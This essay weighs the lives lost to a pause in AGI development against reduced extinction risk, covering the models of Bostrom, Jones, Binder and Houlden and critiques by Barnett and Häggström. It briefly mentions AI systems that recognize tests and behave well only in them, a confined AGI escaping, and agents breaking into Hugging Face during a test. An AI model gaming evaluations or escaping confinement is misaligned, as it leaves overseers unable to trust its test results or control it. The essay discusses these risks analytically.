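Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, compares the lives a pause would save with the lives it would lose. He supposes that AI carries a 2% existential risk and that a ten-year pause would halve it, which he calls optimistic. About 63 million people die each year, and he expects the number to reach about 74 million in 2035, so he uses an average of 68 million. If medicine developed with AI could have saved all of them, the pause would cause 680 million preventable deaths, equal to 8.3% of the world's population. It would lower the extinction risk by one percentage point,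 saving 82 million lives in expectation. Under the same assumption about medicine, even a two-year pause that halved the risk would lose more lives than it saved, because about 1.5% of people would die during it.

Most of the people who die during a pause would be old, and people usually think a death is worse when the person is young. Barnett replies that if AI greatly extends lives, an old person who misses the treatments loses about as many years as a young soldier killed in a war. He concedes that many people might still prefer death from old age, because it seems more natural and the human species continues.

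Barnett's result depends heavily on his starting figure of 2%. He chose it because he was answering a researcher who had argued that a 1% chance of catastrophe was enough to justify working on AI risk. At 2%, even a pause that removed the whole risk would save only 164 million expected lives, fewer than would die in two and a half years. At the survey median of 10%, a ten-year pause that halved the risk would still save fewer lives than it lost, 410 million expected lives against 680 million deaths. A two-year pause that halved the risk would save far more than it lost, because only about 130 million people would die in the meantime.

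The researcher agreed that if future lives count for nothing, a pause does more harm than good when it lowers the risk by less than about one percentage point a year, but he expected a larger reduction. Barnett also gives possible future people much less weight than many pause advocates do, but the two could still disagree about a pause even if they agreed on how much weight to give them.

The case for hurrying is weaker for young people. According to American figures Barnett cites, a 25-year-old man has a 4.3% chance of dying before he turns 45. Barnett's own estimate of the chance that AI will kill him within 20 years is about the same. Many deaths at those ages are accidents and suicides, and AI may do less to prevent them than to cure disease.

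### Andreessen and the record of earlier technologies

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen put the case more bluntly in a manifesto of October 2023. "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives," he wrote, and he called deaths that a suppressed AI could have prevented "a form of murder," as Fortune (2023) reported. TechRadar reported that he named car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war among the causes of death.

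Aging isn't on that list, so his claim doesn't depend on AGI or on a cure for aging. But developers could use specialized systems to reduce car crashes, and a halt to the most capable general models could exempt those systems. The writer in Fortune asked whether anyone was seriously calling to slow AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen had to say about the lives AI might end. A supporter of Andreessen could answer that the biggest medical discoveries will need general systems, so halting them would slow medicine even if nobody intended it.

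The word "murder" also assumes that delaying a cure is killing. Some opponents of a pause compare it to holding a gun to a surgeon's head, since a government that forbids companies to develop cures seems to harm patients as the gunman does. Their critics answer that a scientist who retires a year before she would have discovered a cure harms nobody. A pause is more like the gunman's act, because it stops people who are willing to work. But the operation it stops might kill everyone in the hospital. Whether the government should stop it depends on the odds, which we can't learn by calling the deaths murder.

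Andreessen also thinks people exaggerate the danger. In a June 2023 essay, he likened fear of AI to a "moral panic" (Guzman, *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world'*, 2023). In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes, he says that every technology that matters, from electric lighting to cars, radio and the internet, has made people fear for the world or for society.

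That record is a good reason to start out skeptical when someone predicts that an invention will end the world. But it can't settle the matter, because if such a prediction had come true, nobody would be left to record it. Also, none of the inventions Andreessen lists could make plans or resist correction. He allows that a panic may begin with a legitimate concern, so someone who accepts his history still has to work out how serious the concern about AGI is.

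Other opponents of a pause argue that earlier technologies also destroyed societies. Farming brought wars, slavery and migrations that wiped out whole hunter-gatherer cultures, and most people today are still glad that it spread. On this view, human extinction might be a similar loss if AI beings with good lives came after us. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the case against delay, which is about saving people who are alive now, because the hunter-gatherers who died in those wars never benefited from farming.

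### When the deaths are certain

In footnote 21 of his paper, Bostrom says the extinction probability could be defined more generally as the expected fraction of humanity that dies at launch. A critic applied this to a launch that would certainly kill 97% of people and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would be 42 years, slightly more than the 40 years people have without AGI, so launching passes the go/no-go test. Nearly 8 billion people would die so that about 250 million could live for centuries. Most people would find that appalling, yet the arithmetic is the same as for a 97% chance that everyone dies.

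The critic adds that the gamble is, if anything, the worse of the two, because the 250 million survivors could have children and rebuild, whereas a failed gamble would leave no one. Expected-value reasoning multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. If the only value counted is years of life for people now alive, the total doesn't reflect who gets those years or whether anyone survives the bad outcome.

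A defender of the gamble can answer that it differs morally from the certain version, because everyone runs the same risk and shares the same fate, whereas in the certain version a few people gain centuries of life and everyone else dies. Many people also think that killing is worse than allowing a dangerous technology to go ahead. That distinction is a better defense for a government that declines to intervene than for a company that launches the system knowing the risk.

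The appeal to a shared risk is weaker if a fair lottery picks the survivors. Each person then has the same prospects as in the gamble, a 97% chance of dying and a 3% chance of a very long life. People who wanted only to maximize their expected years would enter that lottery willingly, but hardly anyone would actually do so, which is partly why it seems monstrous.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, makes a similar complaint about the whole paper. He thinks that if you asked an average person what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, they would think you were mad rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He offers no survey, but his guess is plausible.

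Bostrom accepts part of the point. He writes that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once, and in his later models each extra year counts for less than the one before. If someone values 1,400 years only three times as much as 40, the threshold for acceptable risk falls from 97% to 67%. But they would refuse a 10% risk for this reason alone only if they valued 1,400 years at most about 11% more than 40. People who refuse that risk probably have other reasons, such as concern for their children or doubt that they would get the longer life.

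Bostrom can also say that his model shows only when launching AGI raises life expectancy, and he writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Häggström calls the paper's restriction to people now alive "a kind of deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions. The charge is partly fair, because Bostrom writes in his abstract that his models suggest high catastrophe probabilities "are often worth accepting," which goes beyond a claim about life expectancy.

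The footnote objection also applies to delay. A 10% extinction risk translates into killing a tenth of humanity for certain so that the rest can live far longer, which would still be terrible. But just as many people will die during a long enough pause. Those deaths are certain, though AGI might not have prevented them.

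## The case for a short pause late in development

Most of Bostrom's paper is about how long to delay AGI, between the extremes of launching it today and never launching it. He sums up his answer as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He thinks developers should reach AGI quickly, then hold off full deployment while they make the working system safer in the laboratory. Under most of his assumptions, this pause lasts months or a few years.

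He puts the pause late for two reasons. People go on dying during any delay, so waiting time is scarce and should be used when it does the most good. He also expects safety researchers to learn much faster once they can study the actual system. His basic model includes only the first reason and assumes that safety improves at the same pace throughout. He adds the late burst of progress afterwards.

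### When waiting stops paying

The basic model needs four numbers:

- m₀ is the yearly mortality hazard before AGI. Bostrom sets it at 1/40, or 2.5%, which gives people 40 more years on average.
- m₁ is the hazard after a successful launch, 1/1400, or about 0.07%.
- p₀ is the probability that AGI would kill everyone if developers launched it today.
- g is the safety progress rate, the fraction by which that risk falls in a year of further work. At g = 10%, a 50% risk falls to 45% after one year and 40.5% after two.

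For the calculus he turns g into a continuous rate, r = −ln(1 − g), which is about 0.105 when g is 10%. After t years of waiting, the risk at launch is p₀e^(−rt), and the average person can expect this many more years of life:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The part before the plus sign is the time people live before the launch. The rest is the chance of still being alive at the launch, times the chance that the launch doesn't kill everyone, times the 1,400 years that follow. E(t) is highest at

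t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

When the logarithm is zero or negative, no wait is worthwhile and the best launch date is today.

Developers should wait as long as the yearly fall in risk outweighs the yearly deaths. Suppose the risk is 20% and g is 10%, so a year of work removes about 2 percentage points of risk. During that year 2.5% of people die, but a fifth of them would have died in the launch anyway, so waiting adds deaths equal to about 2% of people. The two effects nearly balance, so the best wait is only 8 months. If the risk is 50%, a year of work removes 5 points of risk and waiting adds deaths equal to only 1.25% of people, so waiting is better and remains so for 9.4 years.

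Both waits end when the risk has fallen to the same level, (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), which is 18.6% when g is 10%, so a higher starting risk lengthens the wait without making the launch safer. Developers who followed the formula would launch with nearly a one-in-five chance of killing everyone, which is easy to miss when the results are given as waiting times.

Expected lifespan also changes very little around the optimal launch date. If the risk starts at 20%, launching AGI today gives people an expected 1,120 years of life. Waiting the recommended 8 months adds less than one year, and waiting five years lowers the figure only to about 1,094. On Bostrom's own terms, then, a government that waited several years too long in such a case would lose little.

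In the comments on the LessWrong version, Bostrom agreed that he had picked the 1,400 years "somewhat arbitrarily." But even if people lived forever after AGI, the threshold at 10% progress would rise only from 18.6% to 19.2%, because a longer life makes dying while waiting and a failed launch worse in the same proportion. One commenter was therefore wrong to object that with a million years the answer would nearly always be to launch immediately.

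### Fast and slow safety progress

The safety progress rate matters much more. These are the launch thresholds implied by the formula, with Bostrom's waiting times:

| Safety progress per year | Launch once risk is below | Wait from 20% risk | Wait from 50% risk | Wait from 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
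| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years |

Very fast and very slow progress both favor an early launch. At 90% a year, a 50% risk falls to 5% in one year and to about 1% in under two, and after that there is little left to gain. At 1% a year, a year of work takes only half a point off a 50% risk while the deaths cost 1.25 points, so developers gain nothing by waiting. From a 50% risk the wait is longest, about 9.6 years, when progress is around 7.5% a year. Really long waits require both a very high risk and slow progress. At 1% progress, the formula gives about 31 years from a 95% risk. (The published table has a misprint in that cell, which a commenter found by recoding the model.)

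Under the go/no-go calculation, failing safety research is a reason to go ahead, because if waiting brings no safety, the only alternative to launching at today's risk is never launching. But the waiting times assume a constant rate of safety progress, which rules out slow progress now and a breakthrough later. Yudkowsky and Soares want a long halt because they hope for such a breakthrough, with enhanced researchers solving what present ones can't. They would therefore reject the constant rate that the waiting times depend on.

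### Impatience, better lives and caution

The basic model counts a year of life in the 25th century as much as next year. Bostrom then applies a 3% discount rate, for people who care less about what happens later. At that rate, the 1,400-year life is worth about 33 present years, and life without AGI is worth about 18. The longer life was worth 35 times as much as life without AGI, but is now worth less than twice as much, so people have less reason to gamble for it. With no safety progress, a 50% risk goes from worth taking today to never worth taking. With 1% progress, the best delay for a 50% starting risk rises from zero to 29 years.

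Life after AGI might also be better, which favors launching sooner. If it were twice as good, the launch threshold at 10% progress and 3% discounting would rise from about 15% to 25%. If it were ten times as good, the threshold would be 32%, and no improvement could raise it above 34%. People who survive the wait still get the better life, so its quality affects when to launch only because some people die before then and the rest get it later. Impatience can therefore favor an earlier launch as well as a later one. When later life is twice as good and the risk starts at 50%, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7.

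The third change adds risk aversion. Bostrom uses a standard economic formula, constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), in which the value of a life grows more slowly than its length. His main setting, 0.26, comes from health economists' estimates of how people value years of life. It makes the value of x quality-adjusted, discounted years proportional to x^0.74, so twice as many of these years are worth only about 1.67 times as much.

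The table shows how these changes add up when safety progress is 10% a year. Each row keeps the changes above it.

| Version of the model | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With 3% discounting | Launch now | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| With life after AGI twice as good | Launch now | Launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
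| With risk aversion of 0.26 | Launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

The last row still has developers launching at a high risk. Someone who starts at 50% and waits 8.4 years launches at 20.6%.

This is because the risk aversion is mild. A person with the 0.26 setting would refuse a coin flip between immediate death and a life worth twice as many discounted years, but would accept the gamble if the chance of death were 40%. At 0.35, the highest setting Bostrom tries, they would still accept a 36% chance. Most people would probably refuse even at 36%. If so, they are more risk-averse than his tables assume, and the waits should be longer for them.

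### The burst of progress once AGI exists

Bostrom wants the pause to come after AGI is ready because he expects a "safety windfall" then, a period of faster progress on safety. If safety improved at a constant rate, the timing wouldn't matter. Until AGI exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and hope their methods carry over. Once it exists, they can run it in a confined environment, look for failures while raising its capabilities slowly, and build oversight into the finished network. They can also use the system to speed up their own research. Bostrom expects progress to slow again after a while because researchers will solve the easiest problems first.

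He turns this into a schedule with made-up but definite rates. The last column follows from them:

| Time since AGI became available | Yearly fall in risk | Share of the risk left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| First 3.6 months | 70% | 70% |
| Next year | 25% | 52% |
| Next five years | 5% (10% in some scenarios) | 40% (31%) |
| After that | 2% | Falls slowly |

The risk falls by nearly half in the first 16 months. At the 5% rate, the remaining risk falls by less than a quarter over the next five years.

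Bostrom combines this schedule with the discounting, better life and risk aversion described above. If AGI were available today and the later rate were 5%, the best pause would be 3.6 months for an initial risk of 5%, 1.3 years for 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for 80% or more. If AGI is still some years off, safety research in the meantime shortens the best pause. For example, if AGI is twenty years away and the risk falls by 10% a year until then, a pause of 3.6 months is enough even if launching today would carry a 99% risk.

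Most of the waits are 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years because progress slows at those points in his schedule. If he had assumed that fast progress lasted three years, many of the pauses would be about three years long. His reasoning supports pausing for as long as researchers are learning quickly, but the particular lengths are mostly assumptions. A short pause also doesn't guarantee a safe launch. If AGI were available today with a 50% risk, the 1.3-year pause would still leave a 26% risk.

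Bostrom also considers a decision-maker who can bring AGI forward, and the same schedule then favors hurrying. Suppose AGI is due in five years, launching it today would carry a 20% risk, and research lowers that risk by 10% a year in the meantime. If nobody can change the arrival date, the best plan is to pause for 3.6 months once AGI arrives and launch after 5.3 years, at a risk of about 8%. If developers could have AGI at once, the best plan would be to pause for 1.3 years and then launch, at a risk of about 10.5%. They would accept some 2 points of extra risk to avoid four more years of deaths and waiting.

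Getting AGI immediately is a limiting case, since no developer could really do it. The case also assumes that rushing doesn't raise the starting risk, and that researchers who skip five years of work on weaker systems still get the same burst of safety progress when they reach the strong one. If that earlier work would have taught them how to confine and test AGI, skipping it would make the burst smaller.

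Bostrom offers no measurements of a burst, but there is some reason to expect one. Amodei has remarked that the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, while current ones are strong enough. This suggests that research gets easier as the systems get closer to the dangerous kind, but it doesn't show whether the risk would fall by 70% a year, by 20%, or not at all.

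A more serious problem is that the AGI in this model is harmless until deployment, so its developers can run it, study it and use it for research for months without anyone dying. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any deployment decision. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that switching on such a system in a laboratory is already the critical try. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a confined AGI has a 1% chance each month of escaping and killing everyone. The 3.6-month burst would add about 3.6 points of risk. It would still be worthwhile if the launch risk were 20%, which it would reduce by 6 points, but not if the launch risk were 10%, which it would reduce by only 3.

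The pause also requires a developer with a long enough lead. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading company using up its lead on extra precautions, but he estimates that current leads are a few months. That might cover the first 3.6 months of his schedule. To continue through the following year, the leader would need its rivals to stop too.

### Launching when the tests come out well

Developers won't know the risk exactly, so a rule for responding to evidence makes more sense than a fixed waiting time. In the last version of Bostrom's model, they know only that the risk on the day AGI becomes available is 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and start by treating all seven as equally likely. Safety work follows the schedule above. Each time this work cuts the risk by another fifth, they run a test. A system with a 30% risk fails the test 30% of the time. After each result, they update their beliefs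 using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, and then launch or keep working.

With AGI available today and a later progress rate of 5%, developers who follow the best such rule wait an average of 1.4 years if the starting risk was really 1%, 4.9 years if it was 50%, and 8.9 years if it was 99%. Compared with the best fixed pause, testing delays the average launch from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. When the later rate is 10%, testing instead brings the average launch forward by two years and raises the average risk slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%. Developers are better off in both cases because they wait longer the more dangerous the system looks.

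The gains are small, at most 3.6% of the value people place on their future lives. Bostrom says this is partly because he assumed rare and insensitive tests. More frequent and sensitive tests would bring larger gains. On his schedule, developers run only two tests in the first 16 months. A system that starts with a 50% risk still has a 40% risk at the first test and 32% at the second, so it has about a 41% chance of passing both.

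But the test results would still have to depend on how dangerous the system is. A system that recognized tests and behaved well in them would pass however dangerous it was, and developers who trusted the results would grow confident for no reason. Testing would then be worse than a fixed pause. Bostrom adds that even good tests help only if the people in charge are willing to change their decision based on the results.

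### How many people die in the meantime

All these waits depend on the annual death rate before AGI. The constant hazard of 2.5% a year is suitable only for choosing between AGI now and never. It is over three times the actual death rate of 0.76% and would mean about 560,000 deaths a day, whereas the introduction to Bostrom's paper gives 170,000.

With m₀ at 0.76% and safety progress at 10%, the launch threshold in Bostrom's formula falls from 18.6% to about 6%. These figures are a recalculation and do not appear in his paper.

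| Starting risk | Wait with a 2.5% hazard | Wait with a 0.76% hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None |
| 10% | None | 4.7 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 20 years |

The waits in the right-hand column are somewhat too long, because the model follows people alive today, and more of them die each year as they age. Barnett's projection of 74 million deaths in 2035 implies that a little over 0.9% of them will die that year. At that rate, the wait is between nine and ten years if the risk starts at 20%, and about three years if it starts at 10%, the median answer in the latest AI Impacts survey. A person who accepts the rest of the basic model should therefore reject an immediate launch at a 10% risk.

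Bostrom's own tables support this. In one variation, mortality drops to the post-AGI level once AGI is available but before it is deployed, perhaps because doctors have found another way to treat aging. With AGI available today and a 50% starting risk, the best pause then rises from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 with a discount rate of 1.5%. He presents this as a possible future, but part of the correction already applies, since the actual death rate is less than a third of the one he starts from.

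The risk of other catastrophes, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, could justify the 2.5% only if they would kill an extra 1.7% of the population in an average year of waiting. That is more than twice as many people as die now from all causes, and Bostrom gives no estimate near it.

Discounting makes the error less important. With a 3% discount rate and life after AGI twice as good, using the real death rate lowers the threshold from 25% to about 16%. Starting from a 20% risk, the wait rises from zero to 2.4 years, and starting from a 50% risk, it rises from 6.7 years to 11. But each year of delay now lowers the value of a successful launch by 3.76%, of which 3 points come from impatience, through the discount rate, and only 0.76 from people dying. A government could reasonably care about the deaths and give little weight to the impatience.

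The short late pause holds up better than the basic model, at least for moderate risks. With the real death rate, no discounting and the 5% schedule, the best pause for a starting risk of 20% is still 1.3 years, though for 50% it grows from 1.3 years to 6.3. The pause for a 20% risk stays short because safety progress has nearly stopped by then. If progress slowed only to 10% a year, that pause would also last about 6.3 years. The advice to hurry changes too, since reaching AGI sooner still helps if research beforehand lowers the risk by 5% a year, but not if it lowers the risk by 10%. The case for a short pause therefore depends much less on the 170,000 daily deaths than on whether safety research speeds up when AGI arrives and then slows down so soon.

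Nobody in the long discussion under the LessWrong version makes this objection to the hazard. One commenter came closest, fearing an endless delay. The commenter argued that if the living always have 40 years left on average and the optimal wait under the model is three years, it will still be three years whenever anyone reruns the calculation. This overlooks the safety progress made in the meantime. After a year the risk is lower, and the remaining wait is two years. A smaller problem of this kind does exist, because babies born during the wait make the living population younger than the survivors of today's population. A government that reran the calculation for everyone then alive would therefore want to wait somewhat longer than it had planned.

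### Häggström's reply

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström treats Bostrom's paper as an argument for acceleration, a position he calls abhorrent under present circumstances. He notes that in some cases an immediate launch comes out best even at a 95% risk. In the basic model, that happens only when safety research makes no progress. With progress of just 0.1% a year, the best wait at that starting risk is 17 years, and with no progress and 3% discounting, the best choice is never to launch. Häggström also leaves out the "slow to berth" half of Bostrom's advice. His description is fairer to the other half, since in many scenarios Bostrom does have developers reach AGI sooner than they otherwise would.

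Häggström's objection about what people want is stronger. Bostrom says an old woman might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but he thinks such concerns roughly cancel out because her grandchildren might accept an earlier launch for hers. Häggström replies that this covers only people already alive. He cares about future generations too, and no setting in the model can represent that. He also complains that the paper never mentions consent, and he has nightmares about policymakers taking it literally.

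Bostrom answered similar complaints under the LessWrong version. He wrote that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks its implications are worth working out because it may be part of a more plausible view. He asked readers not to fixate on the numbers. He also said that if people could somehow become safe, both individually and collectively, the same view would favor a much slower pace. He warned that the companion analysis, which would count future generations, might never be finished. The paper was still marked version 1.0 in August 2026.

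The commenter who found the misprint estimated how much the omission matters by asking what would happen if people gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. With a 20% initial risk and 10% annual safety progress, the wait grew from 8 months to 11 years, and people could still expect about 1,000 years of life. The wait grows so much because ten extra years of waiting reduce life expectancy only a little, while the risk of extinction falls from nearly 19% to about 6%.

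An earlier paper, Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), considers the survival of humanity instead of the lives of individuals. Its rule is similar, except that the danger in waiting is that some other disaster ends humanity first. Developers should deploy when the yearly proportional gain in the chance of success has fallen to the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. If that background risk never falls below some minimum above zero, they should deploy eventually, however dangerous the system, because otherwise something else is certain to destroy humanity. But with a background risk of 0.1% a year, a 20% starting risk from AGI and 10% safety progress a year, the rule gives a wait of about 29 years.

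## What economic models say about growth, longer lives and extinction risk

Binder's 29-year wait is so long because his model doesn't count deaths during the wait. It also leaves out any income or extra years of life that people would gain if AGI succeeded. Economists have modeled both benefits and found that the acceptable risk depends heavily on how much people value extra income and on whether AI lengthens lives.

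### Background risk against launch risk

To derive Binder's rule, let b be the yearly background risk of extinction and x the risk that AGI would be fatal if developers launched it now. Humanity's chance of coming through is the chance that it survives until the launch, times 1 − x. Waiting shrinks the first factor at rate b. If research lowers x at rate r, waiting also raises the second factor at the proportional rate rx/(1 − x). Developers should launch when the two rates are equal:

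rx/(1 − x) = b, which gives x* = b/(b + r)

With a background risk of 0.1% a year and safety progress of 10% a year (r ≈ 0.105), x* is just under 1%. The wait from a starting risk x₀ is (1/r) × ln(x₀/x*), which is 29 years for a starting risk of 20%. The wait depends heavily on the background risk. It would be about 51 years at 0.01% a year and about 8 years at 1%.

Binder notes that a government might consider only its own survival. If it feared a 1% yearly chance of being destroyed in a nuclear war, it would accept a risk of almost 9% to launch AGI. A safety technique that cut the risk from 12% to 8% could then make humanity less safe, because this government would launch a system it would otherwise have held back.

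### Trading extinction risk for income

*The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper by the Stanford economist Charles Jones that appeared in a journal in 2024, starts with income alone. In its model, a planner who weighs everyone's welfare can run an AI for T years. Each year of use raises consumption per person at rate g and carries a risk δ of killing everyone. Consumption rises from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and humanity's chance of surviving is e^(−δT). Jones assumes for simplicity that all the growth and risk arrive at once and that survivors keep the final level of consumption forever.

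To weigh another year of growth against the risk of death, Jones uses v(c), the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption. Americans' typical value is about $250,000 for a year of life, against consumption of about $40,000, so v is about 6. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as δ × v(c) is less than g. The planner therefore stops when

v(c*) = g/δ

Jones sets g, the annual growth rate with AI, at 10%, five times the American average of the past 150 years. If δ, the annual risk of extinction from AI, is 1%, the planner stops running the AI once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. Life eventually becomes that valuable because, as people get richer, extra money is less useful to them and they have more to lose by dying.

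The parameter γ sets how quickly extra consumption loses value. It comes from the constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) formula, which Bostrom applied to length of life and which is used here for income. At γ = 1, called log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. At γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and even unlimited wealth would make a year of life only a sixth better than an average American's year today.

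| γ | Years of running the AI | Consumption at the end | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If δ is 2% instead, the planner never switches the AI on, whichever γ applies. A year of running it would bring a loss equivalent to 2% × 6, or 12% of consumption, for a gain of 10%. Jones says both risk figures are made up, so the important result is how sharply the answer changes between them.

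The figures also assume an average American's consumption. At γ = 2, someone who consumes half as much values a year of life at 2.5 times their annual consumption. For them, the 2% risk would be as bad as losing 5% of their consumption, against the same 10% gain. Poorer people therefore have more reason to accept the risk in exchange for growth.

### Why longer lives change the answer

Jones then gives the planner a single choice between launching AI and never launching it. A launch immediately kills everyone with probability δ. If people survive, consumption grows at 10% a year instead of 2%, and mortality may also fall from 1% a year to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The planner should launch if δ is below

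δ* = 1 − U₀/U₁

where U₀ is total discounted welfare without AI and U₁ is total discounted welfare after a successful launch. Jones also tries a "singularity," in which consumption becomes infinite at once. These are the highest risks the planner would accept:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly log) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
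| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

At γ = 2, faster growth alone justifies an extinction risk of up to 4.9%, but halving mortality as well raises the limit to 29%. The benefit from extra income has a ceiling, whereas in this model each extra year of life is worth as much as the last, apart from discounting. Most of the 29% comes from lower mortality alone. The planner discounts the future by 1% a year for impatience, net of births, and by another 1% for deaths. Halving mortality therefore cuts the total discount rate from 2% to 1.5%, which raises the value of a constant stream of welfare from 50 years of today's welfare to 67. A 25% chance of losing everything would cancel that gain.

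The limit on acceptable extinction risk depends heavily on γ if AI only raises incomes, and much less if it also halves mortality. As γ rises from about 1 to 3, the limit for growth alone falls from 35% to 1.9%, and the limit for infinite consumption falls from 93.4% to 2.6%. With mortality halved, the limit stays between 26% and 31% for γ of 2 or 3, however rich people become. Someone who accepts γ = 2 and puts the extinction risk at 10%, the median in the latest AI Impacts survey, should therefore refuse AI that only makes people rich but might accept AI that also halves mortality.

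If each extra year of life were also worth less than the one before, as in Bostrom's mild risk aversion about length of life, the 29% in Jones's model would fall to about 22%. If AI defeated aging and mortality fell to 0.07%, the limit at γ = 2 would rise to about 50%. That is far below the 97% in Bostrom's go/no-go model, mainly because Jones's planner discounts later years and starts from a death rate much closer to the real one.

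Giving the future more weight can raise or lower the acceptable extinction risk. Jones lowers the discount rate, net of births, from 1% to −0.45%. At γ = 2, this reduces the acceptable risk for infinite consumption from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction destroys more of what the planner values. But if AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30.4% to 91.2%.

The 91.2% figure depends heavily on the model's assumption of a constant birth rate. Under that assumption, lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever, and with so little discounting, the extra people account for most of total welfare. Jones gives another example to show that the acceptable risk can be high without faster population growth. In it, the same number of people are born each year, and AI doubles their lifespans. The acceptable risk is then up to 50%, which is still very high but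 far below 91.2%.

Growiec and Prettner (2025) point out in *The Economics of p(doom)* that, for a planner who discounts the future heavily, early gains from growth may outweigh extinction even when eventual extinction is certain. Few people who worry about extinction would accept that as a reason to go ahead with AGI.

Jones acknowledges two limits of his work. His planner treats a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of a tenth of the population, although many people think extinction is worse. He also leaves out safety research, and writes that it may be best to delay AI until the risk can't be reduced any further.

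### What a pause adds

Tom Houlden fills part of this gap in an online extension also called *The AI Dilemma*. He first lets the economy grow by 2% a year even without AI. This baseline growth shortens the optimal period of running the AI from 37 years to 15, assuming nearly log utility, 10% growth from AI and a 1% yearly risk of extinction. At γ = 2 and ordinary discount rates, the planner would no longer run the AI at all.

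Houlden then considers a six-month pause before a more productive AI that brings 30% growth at a 1% yearly risk. He assumes that the pause lowers the yearly risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause raises total discounted welfare by 3.27% in the best case and lowers it by about 0.4% in the worst. It helps only if extra income loses value slowly as people get richer, and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger cut in risk.

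He also calculates the best pause length if the yearly risk falls by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. In one case the best pause is five years, which at 10% a year lowers the risk from 1% to 0.6%. In another it is 13 years, which lowers the risk to 0.27%. In his original table, the best choice was not to pause when extra income lost value quickly, but in August 2025 he reported an error in the code. It had selected pause lengths that were better than similar lengths but not the best overall. With the corrected code, pausing is worthwhile in more cases.

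The error shows how a search like this can stop at "no pause" when a short pause would do harm but a long one would do good. A loss from six months of waiting is therefore weak evidence against waiting five years. But none of these pauses causes any deaths in Houlden's model, because the population is constant and people lose only income while they wait, so we can't use his results to decide how long to delay a cure for aging.

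### Paying for safety instead of waiting

Governments could also spend money to try to lower the risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI will be developed and asks how much of its income a country should spend on making AI safer. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person (about $85,000). He compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

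How much the country should spend depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In Jones's main case, AI poses a one-time 1% risk of extinction ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If the risk starts at 0.5%, the best policy is to spend 8.3% a year. These results give no weight to future generations. Counting one future generation the size of today's population raises the 15.8% to 29.5%.

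Because the inputs are uncertain, Jones ran the calculation 10 million times with values drawn at random, including starting risks from 0% to 2%. On average, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk was 8.1% of GDP a year. In 65% of runs it was best to spend at least 1%, but in 33% it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was small or the money did little to reduce it.

These results depend less on γ than the limits for growth did. If the value of life is held fixed, the main figure would be about 18% with log utility and about 14% at γ = 3. The results depend much more on what the money can achieve, which nobody has measured. Jones said in an article for Stanford's business school (Gilson, 2026) that he can't say exactly what the right number is.

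Shulman and Thornley also support the broader conclusion in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, where they argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending against catastrophes, even without special concern for the far future.

If the whole world achieved the risk reduction in Jones's main case, it would save about 27 million expected lives. Delaying a guaranteed cure for aging by a little over five months would result in as many expected deaths. Where money can buy the same safety, spending is better than waiting. But some research needs time more than money, and more funding would do little to speed up experiments that require a system nobody has built yet.

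### Growing out of a dangerous period

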